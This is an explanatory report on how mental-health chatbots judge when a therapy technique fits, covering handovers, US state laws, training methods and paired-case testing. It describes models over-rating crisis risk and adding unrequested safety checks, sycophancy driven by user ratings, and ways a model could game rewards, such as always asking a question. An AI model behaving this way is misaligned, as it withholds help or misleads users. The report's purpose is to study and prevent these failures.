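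Sometimes the chatbot can try a technique briefly instead of asking first. It can suggest to the man with the driving test that they spend two minutes on one of his reasons for expecting to fail, and stop if he has been over it before. Afterwards it can ask, "Did that add anything?" If he says no, the chatbot has learned as much as it would have from asking first, and the trial took only two minutes.

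A trial would be a mistake with the woman. If the technique reduced her fear, she would report that it had worked, and she might be in more danger than before. Trials are suitable only when the person can notice any harm straight away and stopping undoes it.

### The burden of questions

One objection to asking questions first is that distressed people come to a chatbot for help, not an interview. Someone crying at three in the morning may close the app if she has to answer questions before she gets help. Questions can also make a person feel that she must prove she deserves it.

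A second question can add much less than the first, which is a good argument against long lists of questions. In the woman's case, the first question adds 0.395 to the value of the reply on the optimistic estimate. A second, equally accurate question with independent errors adds only about 0.02, because it would catch a few more of the dangerous cases but also raise false alarms about more of the women who could benefit. Almost any burden from asking it would outweigh that gain.

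The objection applies much less to a single question when a mistake could do serious harm. The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues asked for more detail than the chatbots did, but the clients were fictional, so the study doesn't show whether real clients would tire of the questions.

The chatbot can also make a question easier to answer. A user who can barely type can still answer yes or no, or choose between two options, such as talking about what happened and doing something to calm down.

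### Handing over without abandoning the user

The clearest reason to hand over is immediate danger, such as an abusive partner at the door or a plan for suicide. Some techniques, such as exposure to a traumatic memory, also need a clinician. Someone who keeps getting worse despite several attempts to help may need human help too, even if no single message is alarming.

A chatbot can also hand over too readily. The test by Lv and colleagues asked models to rate users' crisis severity on a five-level scale. The best model was right 72% of the time in English and the worst 42%. Most models overestimated the severity when the signals conflicted. When a user was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, several models rated the risk as raised because of isolated negative phrases. Sending this user to a crisis line would probably make them feel misunderstood, and they might be less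 open next time. If the danger is unclear and not immediate, the chatbot should ask about it directly before handing over.

How an AI hands over a client matters as much as when. In the study by Iftikhar and colleagues, one psychologist criticised a chatbot for turning away a lonely client and wanted it to compassionately explain the limits of its training. Another said that ideally the client would have gone directly to a person with more training. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that such a handover takes planning, based on the client's needs and the help available to them.

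A service with its own staff can have someone ready to join the conversation. A general chatbot usually can't transfer the user to anyone, so it has to make the next step as easy as possible. It could tell the woman that a domestic violence adviser can judge the danger better than it can, and give her the number of a specific service. Because her partner checks her phone, it should suggest that she call from a friend's phone or from work. It can also help her decide what to say first, since many people put off a call because they don't know how to begin.

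If she isn't ready to call, the chatbot can accept that and keep helping with things that don't depend on judging how dangerous he is, such as deciding whom she could stay with. It should mention the number again if she reports something new, but not in every message. If she writes that he is breaking down the door, the chatbot should give the emergency number in the first line and add nothing that would slow her down.

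### Laws on AI therapeutic decisions

In some US states, the law limits who may make these choices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in effect since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They may use AI-generated treatment plans only after reviewing and approving them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

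Illinois bans therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions, so a therapist there couldn't give clients a chatbot that checks whether they are too upset for a technique, even though that check would make the chatbot safer. The state's ban on therapeutic communication by AI would rule out the chatbot anyway.

The Act is less clear about general chatbots. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could cover helping a man with his fear of a driving test. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It also exempts peer support, but defines it as coming from people who have been through mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot wouldn't qualify. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a news release from the department that enforces the Act, describes it broadly as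 prohibiting anyone from using AI for "therapeutic decision-making".

Other states have since passed laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed seven in November 2026, including Tennessee, which restricts only how companies advertise or describe AI. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by an app company, listed six in October. It left out Colorado and Maine but included Utah, which allows and regulates such chatbots. The table combines these lists and takes most of the 2026 dates from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

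| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI programmed specifically to provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | A mental health professional must provide any mental health service, except in approved research |
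| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Companies may not advertise or present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Companies may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients unless they take part in real time; nobody may represent AI as providing psychotherapy |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 (Moen) or 1 January 2027 (Becker's) | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy |

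The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closest to defining the decisions discussed here. It describes a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or about selecting, changing or ending treatment. If a chatbot's support counts as treatment, switching from questioning a thought to a grounding exercise could be a therapeutic decision. A company that built careful checks into its chatbot might then look more like a therapy provider than one whose chatbot gave everyone the same exercise. Professionals in Vermont may still use AI tools that meet health privacy rules if they review and approve the services.

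Colorado allows more self-help. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) exempts tools for journaling, coaching or "therapeutic homework" if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they do not replace clinical care. A therapist could therefore recommend a journaling tool to an anxious client. It is less clear whether she could recommend one for writing out a traumatic memory every evening, because that exercise is part of treating PTSD.

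California nearly joined these states. Its legislature passed a bill that would have banned therapy by companion chatbots and kept professionals from using AI to detect emotions, according to *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). An earlier California law requires chatbots to follow safety rules with people who show signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, according to *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* (StateScoop). Moen found that eleven states require companion chatbots to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services, which is one kind of handover.

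The state bans may not last in their present form. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the US Supreme Court set a very demanding test for laws that restrict talk therapy based on the counsellor's viewpoint. Before the ruling, *Illinois bans AI therapy*, from the Washington think tank AEI, suggested that the case could show opponents how to challenge the Illinois Act. But the Act restricts who may conduct therapy, not which views they may express, so the ruling may not help the Act's opponents much.

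Congress could have a larger effect. Moen found no federal law on AI therapy as of October 2026, but Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

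## Training and steering a model to make the check

A developer who has written the checks still has to get a model to carry them out. The easiest way is to put them in the model's instructions, and the way that takes the most work is to train the model. Training is also harder to undo, so it helps to know how well the easier methods work.

### Written instructions

*It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, published in October 2026, includes a stop condition in its restructuring prompt. The model has to judge the risk of suicide or self-harm in each message. If someone is vaguely distressed, it responds warmly and continues the exercise. If someone has recurring thoughts of death but no intent or plan, it checks in once and continues more slowly. If someone states an intent or a plan, it must stop and direct them to a human. The model passes its risk rating to an ordinary program, which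 pauses the exercise whenever the rating is high.

The published prompt, which omits the researchers' detailed guidance for each stage, contains no other reason to stop. The conversation moves from a thought to the situation, the emotion, a possible "thinking trap" and finally a more balanced thought. A man with a confirmed leaving date would go through the same stages, and the model would look for a trap in a true thought. It could nearly always find one, because one of the 13 traps on its list is a negative feeling or emotion. If he mentions that he has weighed the evidence, this counts as progress under the prompt, not as a reason to try something else.

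A developer could treat the truth of the thought in the same way as risk. The model would report whether the thought is open, confirmed or unknown, and the program would allow the search for a trap only if it was open. The prompt would need a matching instruction, such as:

> If the event has happened, or someone who would know has confirmed it, don't look for a thinking trap. Help with what follows from it.

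Clinicians can read such an instruction and object to it, but models don't all follow instructions equally well. None of the 30 people who tried the restructuring chatbot was at acute risk, so the study didn't test the chatbot's stop condition. In BN and colleagues' restructuring exercises, Sonnet often added safety checks under the same instructions that kept Qwen and Gemini from adding any. A developer who changes models therefore has to test the instructions again.

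### Choosing a technique before replying

A developer can also require the model to name a technique before it writes anything. Baldo and colleagues tested this with their ten therapist moves. They first measured which moves Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra chose on their own.

In one experiment, each of the three models read a transcript of a human therapy session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In another, the models led whole sessions with 40 simulated patients, all played by a version of GPT-5.2. Another model labelled the moves in every turn. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. "Tools" is the steering method described below.

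| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Same, with tools | Models leading a session | Same, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Showing understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpreting | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Challenging | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Explaining | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
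| Practising a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The models asked too many questions. In one session, a client agreed to talk about setting pay rates at work, a task they had been avoiding. The human therapist began an exercise by asking the client to imagine having just announced the new rates. In 16 of 18 replies, the models only asked for more information, such as what the worst outcome would be.

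The models also rarely started a skill exercise themselves. When continuing a human therapist's session, they practised skills almost as often as human therapists did, because they carried on exercises the therapist had begun. When they led the session, skill practice fell to 0.3% of turns. A chatbot like this would seldom misapply a breathing exercise, but it would fail to offer one to nearly everybody who needed it.

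Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models ask so many questions because of how companies train assistants. Their own prompt may also contribute. It limits each turn to two sentences and a single action, and the listed actions (asking a question, reflecting or proposing a focus) don't include practising a skill. The comparison with human therapists also mixes speech with text. Therapists often say "mm-hm" and "right", which can count as showing understanding under the manual, and this probably widens the gap between them and the models.

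To steer the models, the researchers turned each move into a tool, a function the model can call. The model had to call at least one tool before every reply. Each tool had a description of when to use the move and when not to, and returned advice on wording when called. For comparison, the researchers put the same descriptions in the prompt without the tools.

They measured how far the models were from human therapists by averaging over the moves:

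mean deviation = average of |model's percentage − therapists' percentage|

Without help, the models' mean deviation was 7.83 percentage points. Putting the descriptions in the prompt reduced it to 7.28, while the tools reduced it to 4.18. The effect varied greatly between models. The deviation fell from 9.26 to 2.18 for GPT 5.6 Terra, but only from 9.49 to 7.53 for Sonnet.

With the tools, the model had to choose a move before replying, whereas a model can easily ignore a paragraph in a long prompt. That probably explains much of the difference, but the tools also gave advice after each choice, which the prompt version apparently didn't do.

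These results don't show that the models checked any preconditions. Suppose human therapists challenge a belief in 4 turns out of 100, and all four beliefs are doubtful. A model that also challenges four beliefs, all of them settled facts, has a deviation of zero on that move. In the sessions that continued human transcripts, about 90% of the improvement came from asking fewer questions and showing understanding more often. Challenges stayed at 5.0% of turns, and nobody examined whether the model was now challenging the right thoughts.

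The tools could still help check preconditions because they can have required fields. The tool for showing understanding requires the model to summarise what the patient expressed. A tool for examining the evidence could require the exact thought, who has confirmed it, and what the person has already weighed. If someone who would know has confirmed the thought, the tool could return an instruction to help with the consequences instead.

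### A second model that tracks the session

In a long conversation, a user may mention a decisive fact in message 3 and not refer to it again until message 40. A second model can keep a record of such facts. Before each reply, it would tell the chatbot what the user has reported, whether each precondition is met, unmet or unknown, and which techniques the chatbot has already tried.

The program in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* does part of this. It gives the model the user's goal, the current stage, the information gathered so far and the model's own recent questions. Background AI agents also label moments when the user's thinking seems to change. Their instructions include a useful rule against crediting the user with something the chatbot said. Without it, if the chatbot remarked that the user's boss seemed to value them, the record might show that the user had considered the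 boss's opinion.

A tracker adds cost and delay, and its mistakes can last. If it wrongly records a dismissal as confirmed, every later reply will treat the man's fear as a fact. Each entry should therefore show the first model the user's words it is based on, and a later message should be able to overturn the entry. Using the same model for both jobs is simple, but it may misread the user in the same way both times.

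### Fine-tuning on examples

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of good replies, so that it learns to write similar ones without lengthy instructions. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) used 1,300 conversations in which people had labelled the supporter's strategies. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to name a strategy, write the part of the reply that uses it, and decide whether to add another.

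In a further version, the model first wrote out its reasoning about the person's situation, thoughts and emotions, and a plan for supporting them. Four larger models supplied examples of this reasoning. Zhu and colleagues then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Half of the available score was for stopping at the right point, and the other half was for how closely the model's strategies matched the human supporter's:

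similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ length of the longer sequence)

If the human reflected a feeling and then asked a question, but the model reflected a feeling and then gave advice, one of the two strategies has to change, so the similarity is 0.5.

With fine-tuning alone, the model used exactly the same strategies as the human supporter in 25.0% of turns. Adding the reasoning raised this to 29.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.5%. GPT-5 without fine-tuning matched the human in only 0.7% of turns, but this doesn't show that its replies were worse, since there is often more than one good way to respond. A more serious problem for checking preconditions is that if the human supporter gave premature advice, the model gets the full reward for copying it.

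Training examples have to include situations where a technique doesn't fit. Transcripts of good therapy may contain few of these, because the therapist usually ruled out unsuitable techniques during an earlier assessment. A developer can write the missing cases, but whoever writes the replies should know only what the conversation contains. If the writer knows that the user's fear is true but the user hasn't said so, a reply that relies on that fact will teach the model to guess, even if the reply looks perfect. When the conversation lacks a fact needed to decide whether a technique fits, the example should show the model asking about it.

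### Scoring each turn

A model trained to copy human supporters gets no information about what happens after a reply. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each reply and then look at how the conversation develops. One model acts as the person seeking help, another as the supporter and a third as the judge.

The system tries several strategies at the same point in a conversation and simulates what follows each one. The judge rates every reply from 1 to 5 for empathy (E), quality of information (I), naturalness (N) and how well the strategy suits the person at that moment (S):

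reward = (0.1 × E + 0.1 × I + 0.1 × N + 0.2 × S) ÷ 2.5

A strategy's value is the average reward over up to three later turns. Training aims to make the model choose each strategy with a probability proportional to the reward that can follow it. If one strategy leads to branches with a total reward of 6 and the only alternative leads to a total of 3, the model should choose the first about two-thirds of the time.

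The resulting model matched the reference strategies in 65.1% of turns on one dataset, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o, now an old model. Human judges preferred its replies in 48.5% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 16.3%. When Zou and colleagues removed supervision of intermediate turns, the model's score for choosing strategies fell from 63.6 to 47.5.

The judge is instructed to give a low mark to a strategy that is premature or poorly timed, so the reward covers part of the check. However, the marking guide has no specific criterion for whether a thought is true. High marks on the other criteria can also make up for a bad choice of strategy. Suppose the chatbot warmly and fluently asks the man who lost his job for contrary evidence, and gets 5 for empathy, 4 for information, 5 for naturalness and 2 for strategy. Its reward is 0.72, while a plainer reply that helps with his severance terms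 and gets 3, 3, 3 and 4 on the same criteria has a reward of 0.68.

The simulated person has a private background, reveals at most one new detail per turn, and may leave if the supporter seems generic. If the person leaves early, that branch's value is zero. A misapplied technique could therefore lose reward later, even if the judge liked its wording, but only if the simulated person reacts as a real one would.

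### Rewarding what the person needs now

In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (November 2026), Bo, Feng and colleagues reward a model for changes in a simulated user instead of scoring its reply. The simulator tracks the user's mood, agitation, understanding of the problem and plans. It assumes that people can best use help with their thinking when they are moderately agitated.

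Each simulated user has a curve that turns agitation, from 0 to 1, into a weight w for help with thinking. On one such curve, w is 1 at an agitation of 0.5, but 0.71 at 0.7 and only 0.13 at 0.9. The reward is then

reward = w × gain in thinking + (1 − w) × gain in mood

If someone is at 0.9, close to panic, a reply that improves mood by 6 points and thinking by 2 scores 5.48, while one that improves mood by 2 and thinking by 6 scores 2.52.

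If one gain is positive and the other negative, the formula weights them equally instead. For example, a chatbot might soothe the same user by agreeing with a false belief, improving mood by 6 points and worsening thinking by 4. The usual weights would give this reply 4.70, but equal weights give it 1. This makes it harder for the model to earn a high reward by comforting people in ways that worsen their understanding of their situation.

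During training, the model writes four replies to the same message. The simulator continues the conversation for a couple of turns after each, and training reinforces the replies that did better than the group's average. Bo and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on selected examples, then trained it this way. The simulator's combined score for mood and thinking rose from 58.9 before any training to 73.5 after fine-tuning and 79.1 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement. With fixed, equal reward weights, the score reached only 74.5, so adjusting the reward to the user's state seems to have mattered more than reinforcement learning itself.

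The improvement is less impressive because the same simulator trained the model and scored it. Four human annotators mostly preferred the model's conversations to those of a model that another team had trained to improve mood alone. With simulated users whose curves differed from those in training, reinforcement learning raised the score by less, from 71.6 to 73.4. Bo and colleagues report that models rank similarly when a different model runs the simulator. However, their model's three scores in that comparison are identical to GPT-4o's on another leaderboard in the paper, which suggests a copying error.

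This reward could teach a chatbot to wait until someone is calm enough to think, but it doesn't teach the chatbot to check whether the person's thought is true. For example, someone can be calm and still be right that he has lost his job.

### Rewards that favour agreement or withdrawal

Companies can also train on ratings from real users, such as thumbs-up clicks. This avoids the problems of simulated users but rewards whatever people like at the time. Suppose 85 of 100 users in the payroll analyst's position approve when the chatbot promises they will keep their jobs, but only 60 approve when it says nobody will know until the 14th. Training on these ratings makes the promise more likely, even if the relief lasts ten minutes. Similarly, when someone expresses a belief that needs questioning, agreeing with it gets better ratings than questioning it.

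OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Safety training can push a model towards withdrawal if it penalizes only one kind of mistake. Suppose 1 in 100 users who mention despair is in immediate danger, and a judge deducts 100 points when the chatbot leaves out a helpline number that was needed but nothing when it adds one that wasn't. Leaving the number out loses 1 point on average and adding it loses none, so the model learns to add it every time. If the judge also deducts 2 points for each unnecessary number, adding it scores better only when the chance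 of danger is above about 2%. Training then rewards the model for looking for signs of danger. One-sided penalties might explain some of the interrupted exposure that BN and colleagues found.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have described training for emotional conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports work with more than 170 mental health experts. The company estimates that the changes reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%, depending on whether the subject was psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, or emotional reliance on AI. Because it covers only these subjects, the estimate is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT uses ordinary techniques at the right time. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

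Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes rewarding Claude in training for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. The company judges appropriateness by people's preferences and its own view of how Claude should behave. It also counts refusals of harmless requests, which would reveal some cases where Claude withheld help. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude treats excessive caution as a real downside. It allows Claude to give emotional support while showing concern for the person's other sources of support. It also suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message. This helps a model choose a sensible reply when it doesn't know whether a precondition is met, but the model still has to find out which of those users it is talking to.

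### Rewarding both halves of a paired case

A developer can make the check itself the thing that earns the reward. The training set would consist of paired cases, in which one changed fact decides whether a precondition holds. For example, a woman writes that her landlord is going to evict her. In one version, her only reason is that he was curt on the phone after she paid two days late. In the other, a court has set the date. The model replies to both:

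pair reward = 1 if both replies are right, otherwise 0

A model that always examines the evidence, or never does, gets no reward because it is right about only one of the two versions. If each reply were rewarded separately, either model would get half the reward without reading the message properly. A model that guessed at random would get both versions right a quarter of the time.

A correct response has to include help, or the model could pass the court-date version by only expressing sympathy. The model should accept that the eviction is happening and help with what follows, such as finding legal advice or somewhere to live. The judge should have a note of the changed fact so that it doesn't have to work out whether the eviction is certain.

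A model could still cheat by always asking a question. "What has your landlord told you so far?" is polite, doesn't deny the eviction and could plausibly lead to examining the evidence. If the judge accepts it in both versions, the model gets full marks without ever using an answer. One remedy is to add a version in which the fact is missing, and to accept a question only there:

| What the woman writes | Right reply |
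|---|---|
| He was curt on the phone, so he is going to evict me | Help her examine the prediction |
| The court has set the date of my eviction | Accept it and help with what follows |
| I'm going to be evicted | Ask what has happened so far |

The reward would now require all three replies to be right, so a model that always asks would fail. In the last version, the simulation should continue after the question. The simulated woman would mention either the phone call or the court date, and the model would earn the reward only if its next reply used that answer. This would also keep the model from learning to ask and then ignore the answer.

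Such a strict reward can be hard to learn from at first, because if the model examines the evidence in every version, all its attempts get zero and there is no better attempt to reinforce. Bo and colleagues' results suggest starting with fine-tuning on good examples. Once the model sometimes gets all the versions right, reinforcement learning can make that more common.

The model may also learn to react to particular words. If "court" appears only when the eviction is certain, the model can pass by detecting that word alone. Some sets should therefore use the word in both versions. For instance, the woman could write that a court has evicted her neighbour and that she will be next. Her own eviction is still only a prediction, so the right reply is to help her examine it.

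## Testing whether a model makes the check

A model trained on paired cases may have learned to check preconditions, or it may only recognise cases like those in its training. To find out which, a developer needs to test it on new pairs, preferably written by different people about different problems.

### Writing the cases

Each pair of messages tests one precondition of one technique. Suppose the technique is examining the evidence and the precondition is that the thought might be wrong. A cellist writes that she auditioned for an orchestra on Monday and that it has turned her down. In one version she adds, "It's Thursday and I've heard nothing." In the other she adds, "The email came this morning." Everything else is the same, including how upset she sounds. If she mentioned crying only in the second version, a model could pass by reacting to that instead of checking whether she might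 be wrong.

In some pairs the decisive fact should come early in a long conversation, so that the model has to remember it. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. It uses whole conversations because people may reveal suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages. A user can mention a rejection email or a therapist's instructions in the same way.

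### Getting clinicians to agree

For each case, clinicians have to decide whether the precondition holds and which replies are acceptable. They should judge the precondition without seeing the designer's answer. If one of three clinicians thinks the cellist might have misread the email, the designer should rewrite the message.

Agreeing on replies is harder. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated how clearly AI replies acknowledged the limits of AI, on a scale up to 5. One gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first had given nearly all of those a 2. The first gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of 3 would represent neither view, but both psychiatrists could have agreed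 on whether a reply contained the reminder.

Belli and colleagues turned their marking guide into a series of up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions and found that this made raters more consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians using these questions reached an agreement of 0.77 out of 1. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had practised with the guide, so outside clinicians might agree less. Their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

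Raters can also agree on broad questions. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals rated answers to questions from a public counselling forum, and their agreement on overall quality was 0.82. But average scores ranged from 2.60 out of 5 for therapists who had posted on the forum to 4.29 for the model Llama 3.3, and such wide differences make answers easier to tell apart. In a paired test, a good reply and a bad one may be equally warm and fluent, so narrow questions are safer.

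For the cellist, the clinicians might settle on this:

| Version | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| She has heard nothing | Help her examine the prediction, for example by asking when the orchestra said it would decide | Treat the rejection as certain, or offer only sympathy |
| The email has come | Accept the rejection and help with what follows, such as the next audition or a belief that she will never play professionally | Ask for evidence that the orchestra didn't reject her, or offer only sympathy |

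Clinicians who prefer different replies can put both in the "acceptable" column. If a pair has been rewritten and they still can't agree on whether the precondition holds, the designer should drop it. The designer should also report how many pairs were dropped, because a test that keeps 100 of its original 140 pairs covers only the clearer cases.

### Running whole conversations

A test should cover several replies, because a model may accept the rejection at first and then ask for evidence against it three messages later. Designers usually have another language model play the user. They should fix the opening message in advance so that the two versions differ only as planned, and they can give the simulated user private facts to reveal later.

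Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. Bentley and colleagues told their simulated users how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of the conversations matched the intended openness only 36.5% of the time. If a case is meant to test whether the model asks about the orchestra's decision, and the simulated cellist mentions the email unprompted, the model no longer has to ask. The designer has to check when the decisive fact appeared in each transcript, and rerun the conversation if it appeared too soon.

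Simulated users are also too cooperative. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as therapists for simulated patients. Psychologists noticed that these patients shared very openly and accepted suggestions at once. When ten psychologists played the patients, they were more likely to hold back or disagree. A man who has lost his job might object to being asked for evidence that he hasn't, while a simulated version of him would list some. The scorer should therefore compare the chatbot's words with the known facts and not treat the user's cooperation as proof that the technique fitted.

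High realism ratings don't remove this problem, because each message can sound natural even if the simulated users, as a group, hardly ever argue or leave. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave the simulated exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. It would help to have people play the user in a sample of the pairs and see whether the model's scores change.

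### Scoring 100 pairs

A test with 100 pairs has 200 conversations. A model that always questions the thought is right only in the 100 where the precondition holds, so it gets half the conversations right but passes no pairs.

Another model is right in 90 of the cases where the precondition holds and 60 of those where it fails, which is 75% of all conversations. If its errors in the two versions are independent,

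pairs passed = 100 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 54

A model's errors on the two versions of a story often aren't independent, because a confusing story may mislead it in both. With the same totals, the model could pass anywhere from 50 to 60 pairs, so the designer should count the passed pairs directly rather than calculate the number from the totals. With only 100 pairs, the count is also uncertain by about 10 either way, so another model that passes 60 may be no better.

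The number of pairs passed doesn't reveal which error a model tends to make. The table compares four models, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Conversations right (of 200) | Pairs passed (of 100) | Misapplied (of 100) | Withheld (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always questions | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Never questions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Right in 90 and 60 | 150 | 54 | 40 | 10 |
| Right in 75 and 75 | 150 | 56 | 25 | 25 |

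The last two models look almost the same unless the two types of error are reported separately. They would also behave differently in use, because the precondition fails in half the test cases by design but not in half of real conversations. Suppose 1,000 users each voice a fear, and 700 of the fears are open to question. The 90-and-60 model would misapply the technique 120 times and wrongly withhold it 70 times. The 75-and-75 model would misapply it 75 times and wrongly withhold it 175 times. Which model is better depends on how much harm each error does, and a single score would hide that tradeoff.

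### Scoring a clarifying question

The model may first ask the cellist a question, such as "What have they told you so far?" The scorer should let the simulated user answer, then score the first reply in which the model either uses the technique or takes another approach. Scoring the question itself would either reward a model for always asking or penalize it for gathering information it needs.

| What the model does | How to score it |
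|---|---|
| Asks for a fact the user has already given | Score the choice it makes next, and count one unnecessary question |
| Asks for a fact the user hasn't given | Score the choice it makes next |
| Asks for evidence for or against the thought | Score it as examining the evidence |
| Asks several questions and never offers help | Score it as wrong in both versions |

The third row needs an exact rule because psychologists often disagreed about which questions count as a challenge. For example, "What have they told you?" is a request for information, while "What makes you so sure they turned you down?" already challenges the person's belief.

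As in training, some cases should leave out the decisive fact. In such a case, the cellist writes only "The orchestra has turned me down", and the simulated user's private facts specify whether she has received a rejection email or is guessing because she hasn't heard back.

Unnecessary questions should have their own column in the results. A model can pass every pair while asking an unnecessary question in each of 200 conversations, as long as it then always chooses correctly. For someone who is too upset to answer many questions, a model that passes 92 pairs and asks only 15 unnecessary questions may be better.

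### How far to trust a model judge

Clinicians would need days to read 200 conversations for every model, so most designers use models as judges. The judges' accuracy varies a lot between tests. With the yes-or-no questions from VERA-MH, agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried still missed 15 to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered highly harmful. Each judge gave nearly the same ratings when it read the conversations again, so repeating the test wouldn't reveal most of these misses.

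Li and colleagues had less success when they gave eight models definitions and examples of particular failures and asked whether each answer contained one. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real failures that a judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real. In the study by BN and colleagues, judges also agreed poorly on whether replies to exposure patients were therapeutically appropriate, with an agreement score of 0.272.

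A judge can match clinicians mainly because clinicians disagree with one another. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41. The judge is therefore about as good as another clinician, but both could be wrong.

Paired scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes because the judge has to be right about both replies in a pair. If a judge marks 95% of replies correctly and its errors are independent, a perfect model will seem to pass only about 90 of 100 pairs. If the judge is 85% accurate, the same model will seem to pass about 72. The judge's task should be as easy as possible. The designer can tell the judge that the rejection is certain and ask only whether the model sought evidence against the rejection and whether it offered useful help. Clinicians should check a random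 sample of the judge's marks and report how often they were wrong.

The judge should also come from a different company than the model it scores. When Pombal and colleagues replaced their usual judge with GPT-5, GPT-5's rank as a therapist rose in 72% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank itself lower, so the bias isn't universal.

### What existing tests cover

None of the best-known tests isolates a precondition check. For CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 standalone questions designed to provoke six kinds of failure, one of which is suggesting a specific therapy technique. GPT-5 suggested a technique in 85% of its answers to the relevant questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% and GPT-4 in 20%. The professionals reasonably objected that such techniques need tailoring and supervision, but a model that never suggested one would get a perfect mark on this item even if it withheld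 help from everyone who could benefit from it. The item on unsupported assumptions is closer to a precondition check, and GPT-5 did well on it, failing 15% of the time compared with 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

VERA-MH counts both errors, but only for suicide risk. A chatbot loses marks for ignoring signs of risk and loses fewer for raising the alarm when there are none. Ten of the 100 simulated users have no suicide risk. Belli and colleagues assigned the users' other characteristics at random, so these ten aren't copies of the other 90 with the risk removed. Bentley and colleagues used an earlier version of the test in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge found that the chatbot had failed to clarify the user's suicidal thoughts or safety in half of them.

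MindEval includes ordinary therapy. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models on 50 simulated patients, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.83 out of 6. The scoring criteria are broad, however. One of the five covers both using therapeutic knowledge correctly and matching interventions to the patient's needs, so a low score could mean either wrong facts or a badly chosen technique. The model also receives information about the patient at the start, which a general chatbot would have to find out.

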